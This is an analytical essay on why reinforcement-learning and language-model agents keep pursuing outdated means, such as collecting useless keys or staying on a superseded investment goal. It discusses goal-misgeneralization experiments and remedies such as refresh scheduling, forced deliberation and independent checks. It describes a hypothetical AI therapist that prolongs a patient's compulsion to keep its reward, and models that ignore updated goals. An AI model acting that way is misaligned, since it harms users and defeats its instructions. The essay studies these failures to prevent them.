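How long this lasts depends on whether the agent is still learning. If it is, it starts walking past the key after picking up seven useless ones, which takes about 7,000 decisions. But developers often fix a system's parameters before release, and such an agent could keep picking up useless keys in the rare room for as long as it runs. Only deliberation could stop it, and its deliberation estimate is fixed too.

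This doesn't mean that the agent has come to want keys for their own sake, which is a much stronger claim. An agent with a stale value is mistaken about how to get chests open, and more thought would correct the mistake. If the agent wanted keys for their own sake, there would be no such mistake to correct, and more thought would only make it better at getting them.

### How to tell a stale value from a want

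One test is to force the agent to deliberate in the rarely visited room, using an up-to-date model, and see whether it still takes the key. If the value was merely outdated, the agent will leave the key.

The devaluation test, in which psychologists spoil the food an animal works for, can't answer this question by itself. If chests stopped giving rewards, an agent with an outdated value for keys would keep collecting them for a while, but so would an agent that valued keys for their own sake.

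The test is easier to run on machines. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) recommends repeatedly running a machine and an identical copy that hasn't had the same experience, then comparing them. Here, one copy would be made to deliberate and the other would act as usual, so any difference between them would come from the deliberation.

The result could still mislead. Suppose walking past is worth 0.5 and the agent wants keys a little, valuing each at 0.3. After deliberating, it walks past, just as it would if its old value had been stale. To detect that it wants keys, researchers would have to make walking past worth almost nothing. The opposite error occurs if the agent's search is too short to reach the chest. The agent then takes the key even after deliberating, although it doesn't want keys for their own sake.

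The agent's behaviour in other situations is also evidence. An agent that wanted keys would look for them in every room and find a new route when somebody blocked the usual one. A stale value for one action in one room would not produce either behaviour. The agent in the example has already stopped collecting keys in the common rooms, which suggests that it doesn't want them. This evidence is weaker for a neural network, because learning in one room can also change its values in similar rooms.

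### The keys-and-chests experiment

The agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* looked as if they wanted keys. The researchers trained them for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated mazes. Opening a chest used up one key, and the training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. The researchers then tested the agents in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless.

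The agents routinely wasted time collecting all the keys before opening the last chests, and they earned much less reward than in training. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of a maze trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was already carrying. The researchers describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

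This is good evidence that training can produce an agent that over-collects a means, even in new mazes, but it isn't evidence of under-deliberation. The agent was a network that turned each image of the maze directly into an action. It had no planner and made no separate choice about whether to use one, so researchers couldn't test whether forcing it to deliberate would stop the over-collecting. Its value for keys also wasn't stale in the sense used here, because keys still opened chests and the agent had never learned what a spare key is worth when chests are scarce.

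Another experiment in the same work shows how hard it can be to identify such an agent's goal. In the game CoinRun, the agent trained on levels where a coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. One part of its network chose actions and another estimated how good each situation was. The researchers then made the wall passable. The agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there, even though its value estimate was highest just before the wall. Its actions suggested that its goal was to move right rather than to reach the coin, while its value estimates suggested that its goal was to reach the wall.

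### When the mistake is in the reward

An agent can also pursue a means as an end because its designers rewarded the means. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) use a three-state example to show that even a small error of this kind can be disastrous.

| State | True reward per step | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Stay, or try to move to the instrumental goal, which succeeds with probability ε |
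| Instrumental goal | −1 | Stay, or move to the terminal goal |
| Terminal goal | M | Return to the common state |

The best policy is always to move on. It earns an average reward of

ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε)

If M is 100 and ε is 0.001, that is about 0.1 per step. The worst policy goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, earning −1 per step.

Now suppose that the designers don't know the true reward and use a mixture instead:

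mistaken reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

The value of a state includes the rewards the agent can expect later, and β is the share of value in the mixture. The instrumental goal has a value about 98.8 higher than the common state's because it leads straight to the terminal goal. If we set the common state's value to zero and β to 2%, the mistaken reward for the instrumental goal is 0.98 × (−1) + 0.02 × 98.8, or about 1. By this measure, staying there earns about 1 per step while moving on averages 0.1, so the agent stays forever and gets the worst possible true result.

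With these numbers, any β above about 1.1% is enough. This threshold depends heavily on how long the agent has to wait in the common state, and would rise to about 58% if the agent could leave on half its attempts (ε = 0.5). Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment this sensitive. It must have states with high rewards that the agent can't visit often, and states with high value but well below average reward that the agent can visit often. The key-collecting agent's world lacks the first property, because the agent can open chests in room after room.

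When designers learn a reward from people's choices, the learned reward can include value. Someone who dislikes vegetables may still pick them over ice cream because they expect to be healthier. A common method of learning rewards assumes that people compare options only by the rewards they receive during them, so it would assign this person a higher reward for eating vegetables than for eating ice cream. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people take the future into account and compare only single steps, the method learns each state's value rather than its reward, which corresponds to a β of 100%.

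They link this to an earlier experiment by Ibarz and colleagues with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. The agent had learned its reward from people, and it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Their more worrying cases are hypothetical, such as an AI therapist that might keep prompting a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute at a time, because curing the patient would end its reward.

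This error differs from a stale value because the agent at the instrumental goal would be adding up the wrong rewards. Even with a perfect model and unlimited time to deliberate, it could still conclude that it should stay. Severe harm in this example is therefore not evidence that stale values cause severe harm. But a stale value in one agent could lead to a wrong reward in another. If designers trained a second agent by learning a reward from the first agent's choices, and those choices included picking up useless keys, the second agent might end up with a reward for keys.

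### Why rare mistakes might matter later

During training, mistakes in rare states have little effect on average reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves a version of this. Suppose that an agent's total reward in each training level lies between 0 and 1, and that a wrong goal leads to worse behaviour than the right one in only a share α of those levels. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly then loses at most α on average, so training that accepts any agent within α of the best possible average can accept this one.

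The key-collecting agent loses 0.5 on one decision in 1,000, an average of 0.0005 per decision. Training that stops within 0.001 of the best average can therefore leave this mistake uncorrected. The theorem shows only that the mistake can survive, since training might also happen to find an agent without it.

In practice, it survived at much higher frequencies. The same researchers built their own version of the keys game, in which most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the rest had 10 keys and 3 chests. With standard training, agents kept favoring keys until about 10% of levels were of the second kind, which is 100 times the frequency of the rare room. In a maze where a mouse looked for cheese that usually lay on a dish, it was enough for 1% of levels to break that pattern. The earlier CoinRun agents improved greatly when 2% of levels had the coin in a random place. There is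 no single frequency below which training fails. None of these agents had to decide whether to deliberate.

A mistake left uncorrected in training becomes important if the agent later visits the rare state often. If half of its decisions were in the rare room, the key-collecting agent would lose 0.25 per decision, 500 times as much as in training. The agent could end up there more often because its work changes, or because an opponent steers it there, as KataGo's opponents did.

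The failure could also matter if a single mistake were irreversible. Suppose the agent normally opens a chest every ten decisions, and picking up the key in the rare room now traps it for 10,000 decisions. That one mistake makes it miss 1,000 chests, ten times the loss at which deliberating everywhere would be worthwhile. The agent also can't learn from seven mistakes if the first one traps it.

However, if the trap had been there in training, it would have lowered the average reward so much that training would probably have corrected the mistake. The mistake is dangerous when it does harm only after training. For instance, developers often restart an agent that gets stuck in training, but nobody may be able to do that once it is in use.

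*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* argues that an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal is more dangerous than an incompetent one, because it can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. This argument applies fully only to an agent that has a wrong goal, such as collecting keys. An agent with an outdated value in one room isn't planning how to get more keys, so its mistake is closer to an accident, though it can still be serious.

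### Would a capable agent notice?

A capable agent may deliberate by default whenever a lot is at stake. That would catch many outdated values, but not those that cause only a small loss each time. If the agent deliberates only when more than 10 is at stake, it never reconsiders picking up keys that each lose it 0.5, even if it picks up 1,000 of them.

Writers on AI alignment disagree about how reliably a capable agent would keep track of whether its means still serve its ends. In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo defines strategies as having only instrumental value and expects that agents will typically discard them once they stop being useful. But Ngo points out that working everything out from basic values takes a lot of work, so an agent can cache its instrumental goals and pursue them by default in most cases. In a discussion below the essay, Ngo adds that an agent that caches strategies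 and forgets to update them might look very much like one whose values have changed.

Thane Ruthenis replies in the same discussion that people confuse means with ends but that an ideal agent never would. Such an agent might use a simpler goal to save time, but it would periodically look back at what it really cared about. Whether this helps in the rare room depends on how the agent chooses what to check. If it reviews a random 1% of its decisions, it reviews one made in the rare room about once every 100,000 decisions. It could catch the useless key much sooner by reviewing its list of goals instead.

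In another essay, *Value Formation*, Ruthenis describes how general reasoning could correct many stored values together. An agent that can reason about anything can also study its own habits and work out what they have in common. Ruthenis imagines somebody who grew up loving expensive cars and silk pillows, realises that the attraction was high status, and can then swap them for yachts and champagne without regret. Similarly, an agent that understood its keys were all for opening chests could stop valuing all of them after learning about the new locks, even in rooms it hadn't visited for years.

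The same process could also turn a stale value into something the agent wants. Ruthenis expects an agent that studies its own habits to identify their immediate targets as its goals, rather than the reward that originally shaped them. An agent that had to infer its goals from a habit of collecting keys might therefore decide that it cares about keys. The agent in the keys-and-chests example is less likely to make this mistake because it already knows that only chests bring reward. Ruthenis also suggests that some habits could interfere with the reasoning itself, for example by making the agent avoid certain conclusions. Both essays are theoretical, and Ngo calls the idea of value systematization very speculative.

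### Returning to the main goal

Some experiments have tested whether language models give up a means once it has served its purpose. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) call the failure to do so intrinsification, which means adopting an instrumental goal permanently. They had four models from 2024 manage a simulated investment fund. The main goal was to minimise carbon emissions, but the models first had to maximise profit until the fund reached a certain size.

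The longer the profit phase lasted, the further the models strayed from the main goal afterwards. They failed to sell their old, polluting stocks more often than they bought new ones. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models and swapped the two goals, so that the models had to favour low emissions first and then return to maximising profit. The newer models consistently recognised when to switch, and most then followed the main goal closely. In a harder version, they took over from a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, ten steps after the switch was due. When the low-emission phase had lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the whole portfolio within another ten steps. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but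 didn't sell the low-emission stocks they already held, despite instructions to use the entire budget.

These models kept following a means while correctly stating the end. This fits the behavioural claim much better than the claim that they had come to want low emissions. It also shows that an agent can work out the right goal and still not change what it does.

Extended reasoning helped in some cases. In another test, the models pursued profit for 15 steps, and then Menon and colleagues rewrote the original instructions to ask for low emissions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently stuck to the old goal without extended reasoning but usually switched with it. This is consistent with the old goal being only a habit, though the model may simply have failed to notice the new instructions. In the test where it had to return to its main goal by itself, the same model strayed both with and without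 reasoning.

The cause may be that models copy the pattern of their own earlier actions. When Arike and colleagues replaced those actions with random text, the models strayed more as the amount of random text increased, although most of the statistical links between this effect and the original drift were too weak to be conclusive. If copying is the cause, these experiments differ from the rare room because the temporary goal was common and recent, filling most of the record the models were reading. Schulz and Scheuber distinguish changes that disappear when a model starts a new conversation from changes that remain in its weights. The habits in these experiments were the first kind, whereas a stale value in an agent's parameters would remain after a restart.

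## What would break the link between the two failures?

Better training can make an agent more accurate without making joint failures much rarer. In the earlier example, the cached value and the deliberation estimate each fail on 90% of visits to the rare room and 0.1% of visits to the common ones. Suppose more training cuts the cached value's errors in the common rooms tenfold. The cached value's overall error rate nearly halves, from 0.19% to 0.10%, but joint failures stay at about 0.81 per 1,000 decisions because nearly all of them happen in the rare room.

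Halving the cached value's errors in every room would halve joint failures, but they would still be about 225 times as common as the product of the two overall error rates, because that product would halve too. To weaken the link, a remedy has to reduce errors more in rare states than elsewhere. There are ways to attempt this for each of the argument's four premises.

### Refreshing old values

Cached values are worst in rare states because visits are what correct them. An agent that updates its values between visits can choose some updates by how long a state has waited, as well as by how soon the agent will need it. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, used this idea to choose which levels of a video game an agent should practise next:

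P(level) = (1 − ρ) × P_score + ρ × P_age

P_score favors levels where the agent's value estimates were furthest off when it last played them. P_age is proportional to the time since the agent last played the level, and ρ is the share of choices that depend on age. With ρ at 0.1, agents trained on 200 levels of each of 16 games did 28% better on new levels, on average, than agents that practised randomly chosen levels. Jiang and colleagues compared settings and found gains only when the choice depended on both score and age. The method is still in use; *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a training system with ρ at 0.05 that also tries every new task once before repeating any.

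In these games the scores went out of date because the agent improved, not because the world changed, so the evidence for stale values is indirect. Still, a simple calculation suggests that choosing some simulated visits by waiting time could help. Suppose the key-collecting agent has 20 rooms and simulates one visit per decision, using an up-to-date model. If it chooses rooms only by how often it expects to use them, the rare room gets its 22 simulated visits in about 22,000 decisions. If every twentieth simulated visit goes to the room that has waited longest, the rare room gets at least one every 400 decisions, so 22 visits take at most 8,800. That limit would be the same if the agent entered the room only once in a million decisions. The agent gives up 5% of its simulated visits to do this, and many of those will lead to no correction.

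Age needs its own share of the updates because a schedule that maximises average performance may neglect rare states. Search engines face this problem with their stored copies of web pages. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best schedule gives each page an expiry time and fetches a new copy when it expires. But this schedule maximises the share of requests that get a current copy, and the best expiry time for some pages can be infinite. *Online Algorithms for Estimating Change Rates of Web Pages* (2020) likewise notes that the best policy often ignores pages that change too frequently.

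The reason is that refreshing a value in advance can't gain more than

expected uses before the next change × gain per use

If the rare room's locks change every 10,000 decisions, the agent expects ten visits between changes, so a refresh gains at most 10 × 0.5 = 5. If they change every 100 decisions, a refresh gains at most 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 penalty for deliberating. The agent avoids this waste if it waits until its next visit to deliberate about an expired value, when it is about to use the result. One way to set the expiry time is to use the earlier calculation, in which uncertainty grows over time.

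### Recording what a value depends on

An expiry time is only a guess about when the world will change. *Invalidation Contracts for Cross-Episode Agent Memory* (Wu and Canedo, 2026) tests a more precise method on language-model agents that remember how to fix rejected requests to a payment service. The service labels each fix with the version of the data table it relies on. When the table changes, its version changes too, and the agent discards the old fix without first trying it and failing. The labels worked correctly throughout about 9,400 test runs and made the service's responses 15% longer.

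When the agents discarded every fix that relied on a changed table, five of the seven models no longer got any requests right on the first try. Discarding only the fixes that relied on the changed rows avoided this. In the example of the keys, new locks in the rare room should make the agent reconsider only the value of that room's keys.

The agent also has to update values it derived from the changed facts. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (2026) reports on language-model agents that passed work to one another. In 28 runs the plan followed an old version of the requirements, and in 15 of these the agent carrying it out had the new version but still took the wrong action. This closely resembles an agent whose model includes the new locks but whose cached value doesn't reflect them. *PACMI* (2026) addresses the problem by recording which memories rest on which evidence, so that new evidence prompts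 a review of everything that depends on it.

### Giving rare states more weight

The second premise is that deliberation estimates are also worst in rare states. Designers can make errors there count for more in training by giving each visit a weight of 1/μ(s), so that all states matter equally. The trouble is that a larger weight adds no information. In 10,000 decisions, the rare room supplies about ten visits with a weight of 1,000 each, and the common rooms supply 9,990 with a weight of about 1. If results are equally noisy in every room, the number of unweighted decisions that would give an equally precise average is

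(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 20,000² / 10,010,000 ≈ 40

The weighted average of 10,000 decisions is about as noisy as an unweighted average of 40. Training in batches makes this worse. About 37% of batches of 1,000 decisions contain no visit to the rare room, and in a batch with one visit, that visit counts as much as the other 999 decisions combined.

Weighting can also make estimates worse for the common rooms if the model has too few parameters to fit every room. In the earlier example, where one estimate covers every room, equal weights move the best estimate for keys from 0.999 to 0.5, which is badly wrong in every room. Garg and Sagtani's balanced router involved a similar trade-off.

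Collecting more data from rare states is better, if designers can put the agent there. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does this for language models by drawing more tests from the regions where failures concentrate, then weighting the results to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use. It also mixes in ordinary tests to keep any weight from becoming too large. If half of the tests are ordinary, no weight can exceed 2.

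### Forcing the agent to deliberate

Designers who can't increase visits to a rare state can still get more information from each visit. If the agent deliberates on every visit to the rare room instead of 5% of them, it can correct its deliberation estimate in 22 visits instead of 440, which takes 22,000 decisions instead of 440,000. The total deliberation cost for those 22 visits is 2.2. But if the agent can't recognise the room, it has to deliberate on all 22,000 decisions, which raises the cost to 2,200.

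Forcing deliberation on a random fraction of decisions takes less computation. The choice has to be random so that the agent also tests cases it has wrongly dismissed. If the fraction differs between states that share an estimate, the agent should divide each result's weight by the probability that it deliberated in that state. A result from a state where it deliberates a tenth of the time then counts five times as much as one from a state where it deliberates half the time.

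In *Many Steps into One*, Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) use this correction to decide when a language model can reuse stored answers instead of reasoning afresh. In their experiments, they check a random 10% of answers by comparing the stored answer with fresh reasoning on the same question. They prove that if stored answers are no more useful than fresh reasoning, the test wrongly approves them with a probability below a chosen limit, such as 5%. This holds even if the two tend to fail on the same questions. However, the test needs a way to tell which answers are right.

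Forced deliberation can also keep a model from abandoning one way of answering during training. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, began with a model that always reasoned, so it had no chance to learn when a direct answer would do. They made it reason in half of its attempts and answer directly in the rest, then corrected for the difference from what it would have chosen. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way wrote answers 53% shorter on three sets of mathematics problems, and its accuracy rose by 2.4 points. (As described earlier, the benefits didn't carry over reliably to other subjects.)

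This correction has a drawback for an agent that learns a tendency to deliberate rather than an estimate of what deliberation gains. If the agent would have deliberated 5% of the time but is forced to do so half the time, each forced deliberation gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, which cancels the tenfold increase in frequency. In the simplest version of the method, forcing therefore makes learning steadier but no faster on average. An agent that stores a separate estimate of the gain for each state avoids this because it can learn from every forced deliberation at full weight.

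*AdaThinking-E* (2026) gives an example without forcing. A model attempts a question 16 times. It reasons in 15 of those attempts and gets 13 right, and it answers directly in the other and gets that right too. Direct answering looks more accurate, but one attempt is too few for a fair comparison. In such cases, the paper's method favors the approach the model already prefers, provided that both have been accurate. This reduces noise but could also preserve an old habit.

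### Learning from weaker agents

A well-trained agent fails so seldom that it produces few examples of when it should have thought harder. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) got more examples of failure from earlier versions of their agents. Their simulated humanoid robot trained for 300,000 episodes and then fell about once in 110,000, but earlier versions had fallen much more often. They used those falls to train a program that predicted which starting positions were dangerous, and did the same with crashes in a driving simulator.

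They then tested the finished agents in the situations that the program rated most dangerous. Finding a failure took 198 times fewer episodes than random testing in driving, and 3,100 times fewer with the humanoid. They also estimated the agents' failure rate by testing dangerous situations more often and correcting for this. Getting within a factor of three of the true rate, with 95% reliability, took 750 episodes instead of 11,000 in driving, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 with the humanoid.

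The method assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related ways. In the simplest case, the chance of failure is

how dangerous the situation is × how failure-prone the agent is

The weaker agents then provide plenty of evidence about the first factor, which is all the program needs to rank situations. Retesting the situations where the agent had failed in training was less reliable. One humanoid had learned to handle all of those situations but still fell in others.

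A stale value may break this assumption. An early version of the key-collecting agent makes mistakes because it hasn't learned what keys do, whereas the trained agent makes them because the locks have changed. The early mistakes therefore show which rooms are hard to learn but don't predict which ones will change. To get relevant examples, designers would have to change the locks during training and record when deliberation helped. Even those examples might not stay useful. *FIERCE* (2026), which trains robots partly on predictions of failure, notes that these predictions may become unreliable once the robot's behaviour changes.

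*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies the idea to language models. It samples from a version of a model that fails more often, then weights the samples to estimate how often the original fails. If the altered model still rarely produces some kinds of failure, the few examples get enormous weights and the estimate becomes very noisy. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that such methods deliberately cause many failures, which could be dangerous if the failures are severe.

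In *TwiSTAR*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used the failures of a weaker, fast model to train a slow model that reasons before recommending products. Their system chooses between the two for each customer. They trained the slow model only on customers for whom the fast model's top 50 suggestions had missed the right product. On hard cases, the slow model's top ten suggestions included the right product 7.23% of the time, compared with 7.06% for the fast model and 6.92% for a slow model trained on everyone. On easy cases, it did worst of the three. Training on failures therefore helped a little on hard cases, but made it more important to choose the right model for each customer.

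Cao and colleagues also trained a program to make that choice. To encourage it to explore, they labelled a few random easy cases as needing a slower method. The program used the slow model for 10.6% of customers, and the fast model had missed the right product for 86.2% of those. The fast model misses most of the time anyway, so this figure is hard to interpret without the miss rate for the other customers.

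### Deliberating by default

According to the third premise, a poorly trained deliberation estimate falls back on not deliberating. Designers can reverse this by making the agent deliberate until a cached value has earned its trust. Zhou and colleagues work out how much deliberation this requires when the world keeps changing. In the terms used here, the share of visits to state s on which the agent has to deliberate is at least about

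1 − e^(−ν × n / (p × μ(s)))

where ν is the chance of a change per decision, n is the number of checks needed to earn trust, and p is the share of visits on which the agent gets a check. Telling a value that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 75% of the time takes about 21 checks, at a 5% risk of error. If the locks change every 10,000 decisions and the agent gets a check on every visit, it deliberates on about 88% of its visits to the rare room and only 0.2% of its visits to the common ones. The rare room's value usually changes again before the agent can trust it.

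Deliberating in one rare room adds almost nothing to an agent's total deliberation, but the agent may meet many rare rooms. If a room's visit frequency is proportional to 1/k², where k is its rank in popularity, Zhou and colleagues' formula implies that the agent deliberates on about 6% of all decisions. If the frequencies fall more slowly, in proportion to 1/k^1.2, that share rises to about 48%, because the agent spends much more of its time in rarely visited rooms.

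Most of that deliberation may find nothing. If 5% of it reveals a stale value and each correction gains 0.5, the average gain is 0.025, a quarter of what is needed to justify deliberating. The default is worthwhile only if at least one deliberation in five reveals a stale value, or if the average correction gains at least 2. It makes most sense where errors in unfamiliar states could be very harmful.

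Deliberating by default helps only if deliberation is more reliable than the value it replaces. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, five models answered questions about facts that were changed during the test. Using simple counts of successes and failures, they gave 7 to 13.5 times as many outdated answers as they did with a cautious method. On real changes taken from Wikidata, which were usually small, using the counts produced about three times as many outdated answers as a cautious method but was still 3.5 points more accurate overall. The models made so many mistakes when they reasoned afresh that trusting a slightly outdated store was often better.

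Under a more selective rule, the agent would deliberate only in unfamiliar states that also look difficult. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) notes that robots can often handle brief or mild unfamiliarity, so it combines measures of how unfamiliar the robot's surroundings are and how uncertain its actions are. Such a rule should reduce false alarms, but it would still miss stale values in once-familiar rooms.

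### Why a second check can repeat the mistake

The fourth premise is that the agent has no independent warning that a value has gone stale. A second program could be trained to check the deliberation estimate, but it will probably have the same weak spots if it learns from the same visits. Suppose it also fails on 90% of visits to the rare room and 0.1% of visits to the common ones, and that its errors are otherwise independent of the agent's. It then cuts joint failures by only 10%, from 0.81 to 0.73 per 1,000 decisions, even though it is right 99.8% of the time. Multiplying the overall error rates would wrongly predict about a 500-fold reduction.

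A check that missed 10% of problems in every room would be wrong about 50 times as often overall, yet it would prevent 90% of joint failures. For preventing joint failures, a check's reliability in rare states matters much more than its average accuracy.

Checks can also rely on outdated information. In another test in *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans*, agents received the new requirements before acting and adapted their main action correctly in 28 of 30 tasks. They still completed none of the tasks, because a second agent audited the work against the old requirements.

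### Warnings from outside the agent

A useful warning therefore has to come from a source other than the agent's own visits. Wu and Canedo point out that a change to a table on a server doesn't alter what the agent remembers, so the agent can't discover the change by examining its memory more carefully. The version label works because it comes from the server. The uncertainty score that Labiosa and Hanna gave their chooser wasn't independent in this sense, because it came from the reactive network.

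Outside warnings can be unreliable. Many websites announce when their pages change. When Busa-Fekete and colleagues checked the announcements for one set of pages, fewer than a fifth corresponded to a real change, and fewer than half of the real changes had an announcement. They calculate the chance that a stored copy is still current as

e^(−ατ) × f^n

where α is the rate of unannounced changes, τ is the time since the last refresh, n is the number of announcements since then, and f is the share of announcements that are false. If f is 0.8, one announcement means a 20% chance of a change, even if hardly any time has passed. That is exactly the break-even point in the key example. Two announcements raise the chance to 36%, so deliberating becomes worthwhile.

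Warnings may also be scarcest in the states where the agent needs them most. In a collection of 18.5 million web pages that Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe, only 4% had change announcements, but those pages accounted for 26.4% of total importance, a measure that partly reflects popularity. Obscure pages were therefore less likely to have a warning. If people label and announce changes mainly for things that many others use, a warning system can be independent of the agent and still fail in rare states.

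Designers should test whether a new source of information separates the errors. They could build two versions of an agent that differ only in what the check can see, then force both to deliberate in equal numbers of rare and common situations, as described earlier. They could then compare how often the cached value and the check fail together in the rare situations. They should also confirm that the agent acts on the check's warning. *STALE* (2026), a test of 400 situations in which an assistant's memories had become outdated, found that models could recognise an outdated memory and still not apply the new information.

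Zhou and colleagues come closest to such a test. Their system discards stored answers when it receives notice of a change, and it also has a detector for answers that start to fail. They varied how many changes the system received notice of.

| Changes announced | Outdated answers per 10,000 questions, announcements only | With the failure detector as well |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 125 | 13 |
| 50% | 325 | 28 |
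| None | 810 | 66 |

The detector removed about 90% of the outdated answers at every level, so it worked as a second safeguard. But it learns from the results of using a stored answer, so it also depends on visits. In a separate comparison, the detector needed an average of 67 uses to catch an outdated answer, while simple counts needed about 4,000. In the rare room, 67 uses would take about 67,000 decisions.
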